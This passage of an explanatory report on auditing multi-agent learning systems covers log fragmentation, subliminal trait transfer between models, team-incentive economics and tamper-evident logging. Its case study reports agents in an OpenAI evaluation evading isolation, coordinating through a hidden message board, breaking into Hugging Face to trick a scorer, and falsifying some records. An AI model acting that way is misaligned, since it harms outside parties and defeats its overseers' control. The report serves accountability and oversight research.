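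An agent can keep learning without its old policies, so an owner who only wants shorter queues has little reason to pay to store them unless someone else requires it.

### Logs that don't join up

Suppose every junction has kept all the inputs to its own decisions. The investigator can replay junction 7's choice and find that it followed a message from junction 8 that the road ahead was full. To find out why junction 8 sent the message, the investigator needs junction 8's log, and perhaps its neighbours' logs too.

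Those logs may contradict each other. Junction 7's log records the message arriving at 17:50:00, but junction 8's log records it leaving at 17:50:20. At least one clock is wrong, and nothing in the two logs shows which. The investigator therefore can't tell whether junction 8's other decisions in that minute came before or after junction 7's. If each message carried an identifier, the investigator could match its sending to its receipt, and would then know that everything junction 8 did before sending it came before everything junction 7 did after receiving it. Events that no message connects would still be hard to put in order.

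Solozobov points out that when separate subsystems log parts of one decision, they may use different formats and keep their records for different lengths of time. If junction 8's contractor deletes its logs after a week, an inquiry that opens in the second week can follow the chain back only as far as the message.

Even a complete set of messages doesn't show which ones influenced the decision. Junction 7 may have received eleven messages in the minute before its decision, and a neural network takes all of them as input at once. To find the influential one, the investigator has to remove the messages one at a time and rerun the policy, which requires the version that was running at 17:54.

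Solozobov compares four kinds of decision system by how many of six groups of audit information each can supply. Fixed rules supply five of the six by design. Systems of agents that delegate work to each other supply none completely, partly because each delegation can leave the evidence with a different company. The comparison is one author's analysis of typical designs, scored against that author's own record format. It explains well why evidence becomes fragmented, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

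### Influence that no log records

Agents also affect each other without sending messages, as when traffic backs up from junction 8 to junction 7. Junction 7's log then contains a higher vehicle count but no link to the decision that caused it. Competing pricing agents affect each other similarly through the market price. A tamper-evident log, which makes later changes detectable, wouldn't help because the link was never recorded.

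Separating the agents may not close every such route. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate through shared hardware.

In federated learning, participants influence each other through the shared model. The two participants in the earlier example had the losses $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ and $2(x-1)^2$. Suppose the model starts at $x = 0$ and each participant takes one local gradient step per round with learning rate 0.1. In the first round they send updates of 0 and 0.4, and the server moves the model by their average, to 0.2. In the second round they send −0.02 and 0.32, and the model moves to 0.35.

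Suppose the second participant's data turn out to be false, and the server tries to undo the damage by subtracting that participant's share of both rounds, 0.2 + 0.16. This leaves the model at −0.01, whereas it would have stayed at 0 if the second participant had never joined. The difference comes from the first participant's −0.02, which was a response to a model the second participant had already changed, but the server's log lists it as the first participant's own contribution. To remove the influence exactly, the server would have to run the rounds again without the second participant, which would require the first participant's help.

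One model can also influence another through training data that look harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. After this training, the student named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Lists from a model without the instruction had no such effect. In another experiment, the first model had learned harmful behaviour from training on insecure code. Students trained on its numbers gave harmful answers to almost one in ten ordinary questions, even though the filter had also removed numbers with bad associations.

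A model with two parameters, $p$ and $q$, shows how this can happen. Suppose its number output is $p$ and its liking for owls is $p + q$, and both copies start with $p = q = 0$. Training the first copy to like owls raises both parameters to 0.1. Its liking for owls is now 0.2, and its number output has risen to 0.1 as a side effect. The second copy, the student, trains only on the first copy's numbers, which raises its $p$ to 0.1 and leaves $q$ at 0. Its liking for owls is then 0.1, although owls never appeared in its training data. In a model with a different structure, where the liking for owls is $q - p$, training on the same numbers would have lowered it.

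Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result for a teacher and student that start from the same parameters. If the teacher has changed by one small training step, a small step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher. The experiments involved far more training, but they fit this explanation because the effect generally did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models.

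Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the effect to a small share of the tokens (units of text), those where a teacher with a different preference would have chosen a different token. Leaving these tokens out of the training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. An investigator could look for these tokens only by running the teacher alongside a version with another preference, which again requires someone to have kept the old policy.

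Peer-to-peer training often meets the main condition for subliminal learning, since agents that exchange rollouts may well start from the same base model. An auditor could read every rollout and find only numbers or ordinary text, so the record would need to include which model and version generated each one. Each subliminal learning experiment passed a trait from one teacher to one student, so the results don't show how strong the effect would be when each agent trains on a mixture of many agents' rollouts.

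### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented attempt to reconstruct the behaviour of a large group of agents followed an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from each other, but many of them found a way to communicate, and together they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

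Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they could find out. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used free computing credits that they value at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they note.

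#### Which records they had

The agents had used part of an internal software repository as a message board. OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries from it. More than a million were pieces of about 5,900 files, which the agents had split up to share, and about 63,000 were individual messages.

OpenAI also supplied transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, often over millions of tokens. By the second visit the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To test how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and searched for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the authors of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. So the first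 set of transcripts left out most of the attack.

For the third visit, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts of two models from 7 to 13 July for the message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages, with these results:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
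| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts cover only a little over 90% of the activity because many are incomplete. The sample reasonably supports the first figure. If the agents had written only 95% of the messages, a sample of 100 would contain at most one message they didn't write about 4% of the time.

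#### What they established

By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators could follow instructions from agent to agent by linking the board to the transcripts. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received an assignment that led back to the first agent.

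The fuller record also let the investigators correct mistakes. Until the third visit, they believed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but it was the name of an agent. They had also doubted whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent, since any agent could post under any name. They became more confident that it did once they could trace nearly every message to a transcript.

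Accounts of the motive for the attack also differed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, drawing on earlier accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face, described the goal as stealing the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that many of the agents believed were impossible. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an automated analysis classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. The earlier account therefore had some basis but was incomplete. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

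#### What they could not recover

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available. The investigators estimated the missing times by interpolating between moments when an agent saw the real time, for example in a website's reply. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the errors were under five minutes, but the largest was about nine hours. The known times tend to be close together, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without one.

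Other evidence no longer existed. On 6 July, after an earlier security problem, OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages on a previous board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. Later, resets of the agents' computing environments wiped parts of their transcripts. After one reset, an agent found messages on the board that it had written but had no memory of sending. The agents also used other channels, probably for a small minority of their communication. At least 96 of the transcripts contained some falsified records, although all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

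Nobody could have read the whole record in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and sometimes made errors that went unnoticed for a while, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The investigators spot-checked the results but could not rule out that the model had misled them. Findings they could test by sampling, such as the coverage of the transcripts, therefore deserve more confidence than their account of the goals of the agents in the attack.

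The investigators also could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so the policy still existed, but even OpenAI's own researchers could not use it. The investigators could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, but could not rerun the same situation without the message board to see whether the model behaved differently. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later ran the recorded activity through its new monitors, which raised an alert at a point in the record more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This replay tested the monitors on a fixed record, but did not explain why the agents had acted as they did.

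#### The link to training

The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the inquiry's agreed scope. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had learned to collaborate in some training tasks, which might explain why they accepted instructions from each other. OpenAI confirms that a fraction of its training and evaluation tasks allowed agents to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that, according to OpenAI's technical report, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Both facts make a link to training plausible, but showing that either caused the attack would require comparing the model with one trained differently.

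The Decoder reports that, before this inquiry began, METR had proposed a more thorough kind in which investigators could run the models involved, obtain complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also train models with parts of the data removed to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected this to take weeks or months. In the six-day inquiry, investigators had interviews and nearly complete transcripts, but did not have the main model or the training data.

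#### How far the case applies to decentralised learning

OpenAI ran all of these agents and held their logs, so the case doesn't involve learning spread across many owners. It shows that holding the records centrally doesn't by itself make events easy to reconstruct, or even ensure that anyone recognises their importance in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a 27 June alert from a monitoring tool to agents using an improvised message board, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

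A decentralised group would be harder to investigate in several ways. The attack took place during evaluation and involved mainly two models, so the investigators did not have to examine 1,200 policies that each changed from hour to hour. One company could also search all the transcripts for a single address. If 1,200 separate owners had run the agents, the investigators would have needed each owner's cooperation just to learn which transcripts existed, and any owner whose agent had started the attack would have had a reason to refuse.

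## What a joint result can reveal about one agent's conduct

If the owners of 1,200 agents refuse to hand over their logs, an investigator may still know how the whole group performed, for example from the total delay across a town. Economists have studied this situation for decades, because an employer often sees what a team produced but not how hard each member worked.

### Why sharing the result doesn't give efficient effort

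Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed a team whose members choose their effort in private, so that their pay can depend only on the joint output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on that article, gives the argument in full. Let $x$ be the output, $v_i(a_i)$ the cost to member $i$ of effort $a_i$, and $s_i(x)$ the amount that member $i$ receives. The members divide the whole output among themselves, so

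$$\sum_i s_i(x) = x$$

Effort is efficient when it makes output minus the total cost of effort as large as possible. At that point, a little more effort by any member adds exactly as much to output as it costs:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i)$$

A member who cares only about their own pay and effort stops where a little more effort adds as much to their own share as it costs:

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i)$$

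Both equations can hold only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, which means each member receives the full value of any extra output. But the shares add up to $x$, so their slopes must add up to 1, while $n$ slopes of 1 add up to $n$. So no such division of the output leads a team of two or more to efficient effort.

Border calls this version a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth shares, and a contract could cut pay suddenly at some level of output. The full proof applies to any small shortfall $\varepsilon$ in output. Nobody can see who caused it, so the contract has to cut every member's pay by enough to deter that member from causing it. Near the efficient point, a member who causes the shortfall saves effort worth about $\varepsilon$, so each of the $n$ members must lose about $\varepsilon$ in pay, or about $n\varepsilon$ in total. But total pay always equals output, so it can fall by only $\varepsilon$.

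Suppose two members produce $x = a_1 + a_2$, and effort costs each of them $a_i^2/2$. The efficient effort is 1 each, which gives an output of 2, a total cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. With equal shares, each member receives half of any extra output and so chooses an effort of 1/2. Output is then 1, the total cost is 0.25 and the surplus is 0.75. A sudden pay cut when output falls short doesn't solve this either. A member who reduces effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095, so deterring both members requires pay cuts totalling at least 0.19, but output has fallen by only 0.1.

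An auditor who sees an output of 1 knows that total effort was too low. The same output would result if one member had put in 1 and the other nothing.

The budget constraint often doesn't apply to trained agents, because a reward is a number and nobody has to pay it out of the output. A designer can give all ten agents the whole of $x$ as their reward, so every slope is 1. The team reward does this, and the difference reward achieves the same alignment. But the constraint does apply when the reward is money. If two contractors split a bonus pool that grows with the town's traffic performance, and each trains its signals to increase its own income, they face the same constraint as Holmstrom's team.

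### Punishing the whole group

Efficient effort becomes possible if the members don't always receive the whole output. In Border's version of the contract, each member receives a fixed payment if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. In the example, the payment could be 0.9 each for an output of at least 2. If the other member puts in 1, a member who also puts in 1 gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 after the cost of effort, and one who puts in less gets no payment. Efficient effort is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither member gains by changing effort alone. An outsider keeps whatever the members don't receive, and Holmstrom considers running such schemes a new role for the principal, who employs the team.

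The penalty falls on everyone because nobody knows who was responsible. It also allows other equilibria. If one member does nothing, the other would need an effort of 2 to reach the target, at a cost of 2 for a payment of 0.9. Both doing nothing is therefore an equilibrium. Efforts of 1.3 and 0.7 are an equilibrium too, since the first member still gains 0.9 − 0.845 = 0.055. Even when a team meets its target, the result doesn't show an auditor how the members divided the work.

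Agents that learn by trial and error could easily end up doing nothing. Suppose two agents each start at an effort of 0.5. A small increase costs more and earns no bonus, so each learns to do less. A large increase doesn't help either, because an agent acting alone would have to raise its effort to 1.5, at a cost of 1.125. The climbing game had a similar trap, because its best result required both agents to change together.

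The outsider's incentives are another weakness. In the example, the outsider keeps 0.2 when the team meets the target, but 1.99 if one member puts in 0.99. The outsider could secretly pay that member 1.2 to fall short, and both would be better off. 鵜野 (2024) discusses this kind of misconduct by the outsider in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of a 1984 article by Eswaran and Kotwal. *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side-Contracting in Team Production* finds that adding an outsider doesn't help if side agreements can influence what the participants report under the contract.

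The result that a group penalty produces efficient effort also depends on the members not minding risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that it generally fails if they do. He finds that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low, achieves efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other contract that pays out the whole output. A massacre contract can deter shirking without anyone finding out who shirked, so a member's punishment isn't evidence that they shirked.

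### Paying someone to watch

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had proposed a different solution in 1972, which was to have a specialist monitor the individual members of the team. The monitor would keep whatever remained after everyone else had been paid, and so would have a reason to watch carefully. A monitor costs more than Holmstrom's outsider, who needs to see only the output and learns nothing about individuals, but the monitor can identify which member shirked.

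The monitor's work is hard to check as well. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, considers a case where only the monitor can see whether a worker worked, and looking takes effort. If the employer pays a bonus for reports of shirking, the monitor will report shirking without looking. A monitor on a flat wage has no reason to lie, but also has no reason to make the effort to look.

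In Rahman's solution, the employer secretly tells the worker to shirk from time to time, and pays the monitor only for reports that match the secret instruction. Suppose 90% of the instructions are to work and 10% are to shirk, and checking on the worker costs the monitor 1. The employer pays $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ for a correct report of work and $1/0.1 = 10$ for a correct report of shirking. A monitor who checks earns 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of checking. Always guessing "work" or always guessing "shirking" also earns 1 on average, so slightly higher payments make checking the best choice. The scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor what the instruction was.

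Rahman also disputes that the monitor should own the business. In his example, the owner would pay the worker from the owner's own money after the work was done, so an owner who alone could verify the work would never verify it. This assumes that the owner and the worker don't expect to deal with each other again.

A town could test its monitoring software in the same way, by occasionally making a signal break a rule in a controlled trial and checking whether the software reports it. With software, whether it detects the violations that matter is a bigger concern than effort.

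### When a signal points to one agent

Without a monitor, the investigator needs the joint result to carry more information. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition for this in Holmstrom's setting. Let $d_i$ be the number of separate things that member $i$ chooses, such as effort on each of several tasks, and $m$ the number of separate measures of output. Leaving aside special cases, a contract that pays out the whole output can produce efficient effort if and only if

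$$\frac{\sum_i d_i}{n-1} < m$$

Two members who each choose one level of effort need at least three measures of output, because the left side of the inequality is 2. For ten such members, the left side is about 1.1, so two measures are enough.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) studied a related problem in repeated games where players never see each other's actions but see a public signal whose probabilities depend on those actions. Patient players can sustain cooperation if, among other conditions, deviations by different players change the signal's probabilities in different ways.

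Suppose two agents should both follow a rule, and an alarm sounds in 10% of periods when they do and 40% when either deviates. After 100 periods with about 40 alarms, an investigator can be confident that at least one agent deviated. But each alarm is equally likely whether agent 1 or agent 2 deviated, so observing more periods doesn't change the odds between them.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, express the condition with a table of probabilities. One row gives the signal's probabilities for each action of agent 1 while agent 2 keeps to the rule, and further rows do the same for agent 2. The table has *pairwise full rank* if it contains

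$$|A_1| + |A_2| - 1$$

rows that cannot be written as combinations of each other, where $|A_i|$ is the number of actions open to agent $i$. The formula subtracts one because the case in which both comply appears in both lists. With two actions each, the table needs three such rows, and therefore a signal with at least three possible outcomes. The alarm has only two, so it would fail whatever its probabilities were.

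In *Erratum*, a correction to their 1994 paper, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin use a weaker condition called pairwise identifiability. The rank of the combined table (the number of independent rows) must equal the sum of the ranks of the two agents' separate tables, minus one. The alarm fails this test too, because the separate tables each have rank 2, so the combined table would need rank 3, but its rank is only 2.

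This lowers payoffs even for players who never want to punish anyone unfairly. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting and with Uniformly Inefficient Equilibria*, describe two partners who see only whether their joint project succeeded. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, up to 1, and effort $a$ reduces a partner's payoff by $qa^2$. With $q = 2.8$, the partners would earn about 0.357 each per period at the best equal effort. In equilibrium they cannot average more than 0.30 each, however patient they are, as long as they discount future income at all. At the best equal effort, the project would fail 29% of the time even if nobody shirked, so punishing failures would often hurt partners who had both kept their word. They can reach 0.30 by working harder than is efficient, so that the project fails only if somebody shirks.

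A second sensor can separate the two agents. Suppose the probabilities are as follows.

| | Alarm sounds | Sensor triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 1 deviates | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Agent 2 deviates | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If exactly one agent deviates all the time, each trigger doubles the odds that it is agent 1, because 0.4/0.2 = 2. Each period without a trigger multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. When agent 1 is the culprit, 44 independent readings contain 17.6 triggers on average, and

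$$2^{17.6} \times 0.75^{26.4} \approx 100$$

If the investigator initially suspects both agents equally and agent 1 is the culprit, it takes about 44 readings to reach expected odds of 100 to 1 against agent 1 (averaging the logarithm of the odds). If agent 2 is the culprit, it takes about 50 readings to reach the same odds against agent 2. Individual cases vary, and after 44 readings of agent 1's misconduct there is still roughly a 6% chance that the evidence points to agent 2.

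The investigator needs the alarm as well as the sensor. The sensor would trigger in 20% of periods whether agent 1 deviated a third of the time or agent 2 deviated all the time. But the alarm would sound in 20% of periods in the first case and 40% in the second. Together, the two signals meet the condition of pairwise full rank.

An investigator may be able to narrow down the culprit by clearing other agents. Rahman and Obara (2010), in *Mediated Partnerships*, show that a partnership can provide the right incentives if, for each profitable deviation, there is some way for the group to behave that would statistically clear at least one member. A mediator can ask for different behaviour to attribute different deviations. In the town, an operator could put junction 8 on a fixed timetable for a day. If the alarm still sounded in 40% of periods, junction 8's learned policy would no longer be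 a plausible explanation, and the operator would turn to junction 7.

Larger groups are harder to judge from a joint result. In *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output.

### When the agents keep learning

The calculation of 44 readings assumes that agent 1 behaves the same way throughout. Suppose agent 1 deviates for the first 22 readings, until an update makes it comply. The sensor triggers in 40% of the first 22 periods and 10% of the rest, or 25% overall. This is closer to the 20% expected if agent 2 were at fault than to the 40% expected if agent 1 were. An investigator who assumes a fixed policy would therefore reach expected odds of about 6.5 to 1 that agent 2 was at fault, although it did nothing wrong.

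The alarm's rate would fall from 40% to 10% at the same time, which would give some warning. An investigator who knew when the update took place could also analyse the two halves separately, but each would contain only 22 readings. Separate analysis becomes impractical when updates are frequent. Traffic readings taken seconds apart aren't independent, because the same queue affects many of them. If independent readings had to be five minutes apart, 44 of them would take 220 minutes. Junction 7 updates its policy every ten seconds, so it would make 1,320 updates in that time.

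If misconduct is still going on, the operator can stop both agents from learning while the investigator collects readings. This doesn't help with a past incident unless someone saved the agents' policies from that time.

The investigator also has to know the probabilities in the table. Fudenberg and Yamamoto show that players who don't know them can still do almost as well as if they did, provided the signals eventually reveal the true probabilities no matter which single player deviates. They also give an example where this fails. Suppose an agent's effort raises the chance of a good result from 0.2 to 0.6 in normal traffic, but only to 0.4 in heavy traffic. A success rate of 0.4 could then mean full effort in heavy traffic or effort half the time in normal traffic. With trained agents, an investigator can sometimes estimate the probabilities by running saved copies in a simulator, which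 is seldom possible with people.

Independent learners fit the assumption of hidden actions well, since each sees only its own observations and some common result, but they fit the assumption of separate deviations less well. Pairwise full rank concerns one agent deviating at a time, and Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that two players who deviate together could hide the true state from an outside observer even when the signals would reveal it if either deviated alone. People usually have to conspire to deviate together, but two traffic lights from the same manufacturer could start breaking a rule on the same night because of the same faulty update.

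## Logs that no participant can rewrite unnoticed

If two agents start breaking a rule at about the same time, their joint results may not show which of them did what, so an investigator needs each agent's own log. A log's owner may have a reason to change it before handing it over. A *tamper-evident log* can stay with its owner, because anyone who holds a short fingerprint of it can detect later changes.

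### Hash chains and signatures

A *hash function* turns a record of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, such as the 256 bits of SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, calculate it as

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k))$$

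Here $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins the parts, and entry $k$ has number $s_k$, type $t_k$ and content $c_k$.

A toy function shows the effect. Let $x_k$ be the length in seconds of the $k$-th red phase on junction 7's side street, and let $h_k$ be the remainder when $17h_{k-1} + x_k$ is divided by 997, with $h_0 = 1$. After the ambulance incident, the contractor changes the red phase in entry 2 from 360 seconds to 110, just under the town's limit of 120.

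| Entry | Original red time | Original fingerprint | Altered red time | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 107 | 90 | 107 |
| 2 | 360 | 185 | 110 | 932 |
| 3 | 45 | 199 | 45 | 934 |
| 4 | 60 | 452 | 60 | 983 |

If the contractor doesn't change the stored fingerprints, an auditor who recalculates them gets 932 for entry 2, where the log has 185. A more careful contractor would also replace the last three fingerprints. The log would then be consistent, and only someone who had kept the old final value, 452, could detect the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, has the same limit, because someone with enough access can rewrite its whole log, and the change can be detected only by comparing the log with a fingerprint stored elsewhere.

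The toy function is also too simple to be secure. The contractor could change entry 3 to 307 seconds, which would restore its fingerprint to 199 and the final one to 452. A secure hash function makes it practically impossible to find such a compensating change.

Deleting a log's last entries is easier to hide than altering an entry, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. In a short test of the log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a check of the chain caught changes to an entry's time, tool or identity, but missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

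A *digital signature* helps with both problems. Junction 7 signs the statement "entry 4 has fingerprint 452" with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Once junction 8 holds the signed statement, junction 7 is committed to all four entries and can't drop the last one. Junction 8 can't have invented the number 452 either, because it doesn't have junction 7's private key.

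### Merkle trees and published roots

To check entry 2 against a chain's final fingerprint, an auditor has to work through every later entry. A *Merkle tree* shortens the check by combining fingerprints in pairs.

With the same toy function, the four red times, fingerprinted separately, give 107, 377, 62 and 77. The first two combine to $17 \times 107 + 377$, which leaves a remainder of 202 when divided by 997, and the last two combine in the same way to 134. Combining 202 and 134 gives 577, the *root* of the tree. If the contractor changes entry 2 to 110 seconds, that entry's fingerprint becomes 127, the first pair's becomes 949 and the root becomes 315. The other four values stay the same.

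Someone can prove that the six-minute red was in the original log by showing the auditor only that entry and two fingerprints, 107 and 134. The auditor can then calculate 577 and compare it with the published root. For a log of a million entries, 20 fingerprints are enough, and the other entries can stay private.

The root has to be kept where the log's owner can't change it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) compares several options. A fingerprint signed by the owner costs almost nothing, but an auditor has to trust the signing key. Transparency logs and time-stamping services cost little, but the auditor has to trust whoever runs them. Publishing on a blockchain costs more and relies on the chain continuing to operate. With every option, the owner can still rewrite entries made since the last published root, so a town that publishes hourly leaves up to an hour of entries unprotected.

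A root doesn't restore deleted entries. If OpenAI had published a root for the message board it erased on 6 July, the investigators could have verified a surviving copy against it, but they would still have needed to find a copy.

Owners sometimes have to delete data for legal reasons. *aiAuthZ* calculates its chain from fingerprints of the content, so an operator can erase old content without breaking the chain. An auditor can still verify that a decision took place and what its outcome was.

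### PeerReview: participants who check each other's logs

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel observe in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that when several organisations run parts of one system, generally no single party can monitor all of it. The organisations may be competitors. PeerReview lets the participants, or nodes, check each other instead.

The paper illustrates the method with a server that allocates ten units of storage. In the town, the equivalent could be a short road with room for ten cars, where junction 8 grants space to its neighbours before they release traffic. To ask for eight places, junction 7 first logs its request, then sends it with a signed fingerprint of the new log entry. Junction 8 checks the signature, logs the request and the signature, and returns a signed acknowledgement. Each junction now has proof that the other logged the message. Neither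 can add a message it never received, because the entry would need the sender's signature.

Suppose junction 8 grants eight places to junction 7 and five to junction 9. Each grant looks correct to the junction that receives it. To hide the overbooking, junction 8 could keep two logs, one for each neighbour. But each junction has a set of *witnesses*, usually other junctions, and both neighbours pass junction 8's signed fingerprints on to its witnesses. A witness asks junction 8 for every entry between the earliest and latest of these fingerprints. Neither of junction 8's logs can reproduce all the signed fingerprints, as a single unbroken log would. The witness can show this mismatch to anyone as evidence.

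If junction 8 instead keeps one complete log, a witness finds the overbooking by replaying it. The witness loads a saved state, feeds the logged inputs into a *reference program* that defines correct behaviour, and compares the outputs with those in the log. The reference program would not have granted five places when only two were left. If junction 8 refuses to answer, its witnesses mark it as suspected until it does, and the other junctions can stop dealing with it.

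Haeberlen and colleagues state two guarantees:

- *Completeness*: if a node breaks the protocol and this affects a correct node, every correct node will eventually have proof against the offender or an accomplice, or will suspect one of them permanently. Every correct node will also permanently suspect a node that never acknowledges a message.
- *Accuracy*: no correct node ever obtains proof of misconduct against another correct node, or suspects one forever.

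Completeness doesn't always identify the node that started the problem. If junction 9 breaks the rules in a message to junction 8, and junction 8 hides that message, the other junctions may be able to expose only junction 8. An inquiry into who was responsible would have to continue from junction 8.

Accuracy holds even if all of a node's witnesses are faulty, but completeness requires that each node or at least one of its witnesses be correct. If up to 10% of 1,000 signals could be faulty, each signal needs 100 witnesses. Witnesses must exchange signed fingerprints with other nodes' witnesses, so each node's message traffic grows with the square of the number of nodes. When the researchers replayed a day of messages from a 25-user email service, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. They estimated that home connections of the time could support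 about 130 nodes.

Accepting a small risk makes this much cheaper. With nine randomly chosen witnesses, the chance that all of them are faulty is $0.1^9$, so the chance that this happens to any of the 1,000 signals is about

$$1{,}000 \times 0.1^9 = 10^{-6}$$

The researchers combined smaller witness sets with random sampling of the fingerprint exchanges, accepting a one-in-a-million chance of missing any given fault. They estimated that the email service could then grow to more than 10,000 nodes.

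This calculation assumes that the witnesses' faults are independent. If all 1,000 signals install the same faulty update and use their own software as the reference program, every replay will reproduce the fault and fail to detect it. Using different implementations helps, because a replay can reveal where their outputs differ.

### Replaying an agent that learns

A mismatch in a replay proves a fault only if the correct program can produce just one output from the logged inputs. PeerReview therefore assumes *deterministic* programs. Haeberlen and colleagues explain how to make ordinary software deterministic enough, for example by logging the time of each event and the order in which parallel jobs finished.

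Learning agents make this harder, because they explore at random and their policies keep changing. A witness can treat the policy as part of the saved state, include the learning rule in the reference program, and repeat every update. But small rounding differences between processors could then look like misconduct. The witness could allow for small differences, but a dishonest owner could then make small changes without being caught.

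Agents may also run on software not designed for replay. *Accountable Virtual Machines*, by Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, describes how to run such software unmodified inside a virtual machine that records what an auditor needs.

Even an exact replay shows only that an agent followed its program. The pricing agents of Calvano and colleagues would pass this check, because their high prices came from a learning rule that worked as written. Haeberlen and colleagues similarly distinguish the letter of a protocol from its spirit.

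A witness can easily replay an agent's random choices if the agent discloses its seed, but can then predict the agent's future choices too. A rival firm witnessing a pricing agent, for example, would know when the agent was about to try a random price. Choosing a new seed after each audit isn't a safe fix, because a dishonest owner could pick a favourable one.

Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2009), in *CSAR*, use a function that anyone can calculate but only the agent can reverse. In a small example, the function cubes a number and takes the remainder after division by 33. The agent starts from 5 and uses a secret exponent, 7, to find the number whose cube leaves 5:

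$$5^7 \bmod 33 = 14, \qquad 14^3 \bmod 33 = 5$$

The agent gives 14 to the witness, who can check it by cubing. The next number in the sequence is 20, which the witness can't calculate in advance without the secret exponent. The agent hashes the numbers in this sequence to get its random draws. Anyone could work out the secret exponent for 33, so the experiments used a 1,024-bit number instead. The starting number comes from a joint coin toss between the agent and its witnesses, so the agent can't choose it alone.

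On a server of the time, the agent took 19 microseconds to generate a draw and the witness took 6.1 microseconds to check it. In a one-hour simulation of a file server that billed its clients by random sampling, the method made the log only 0.3% larger.

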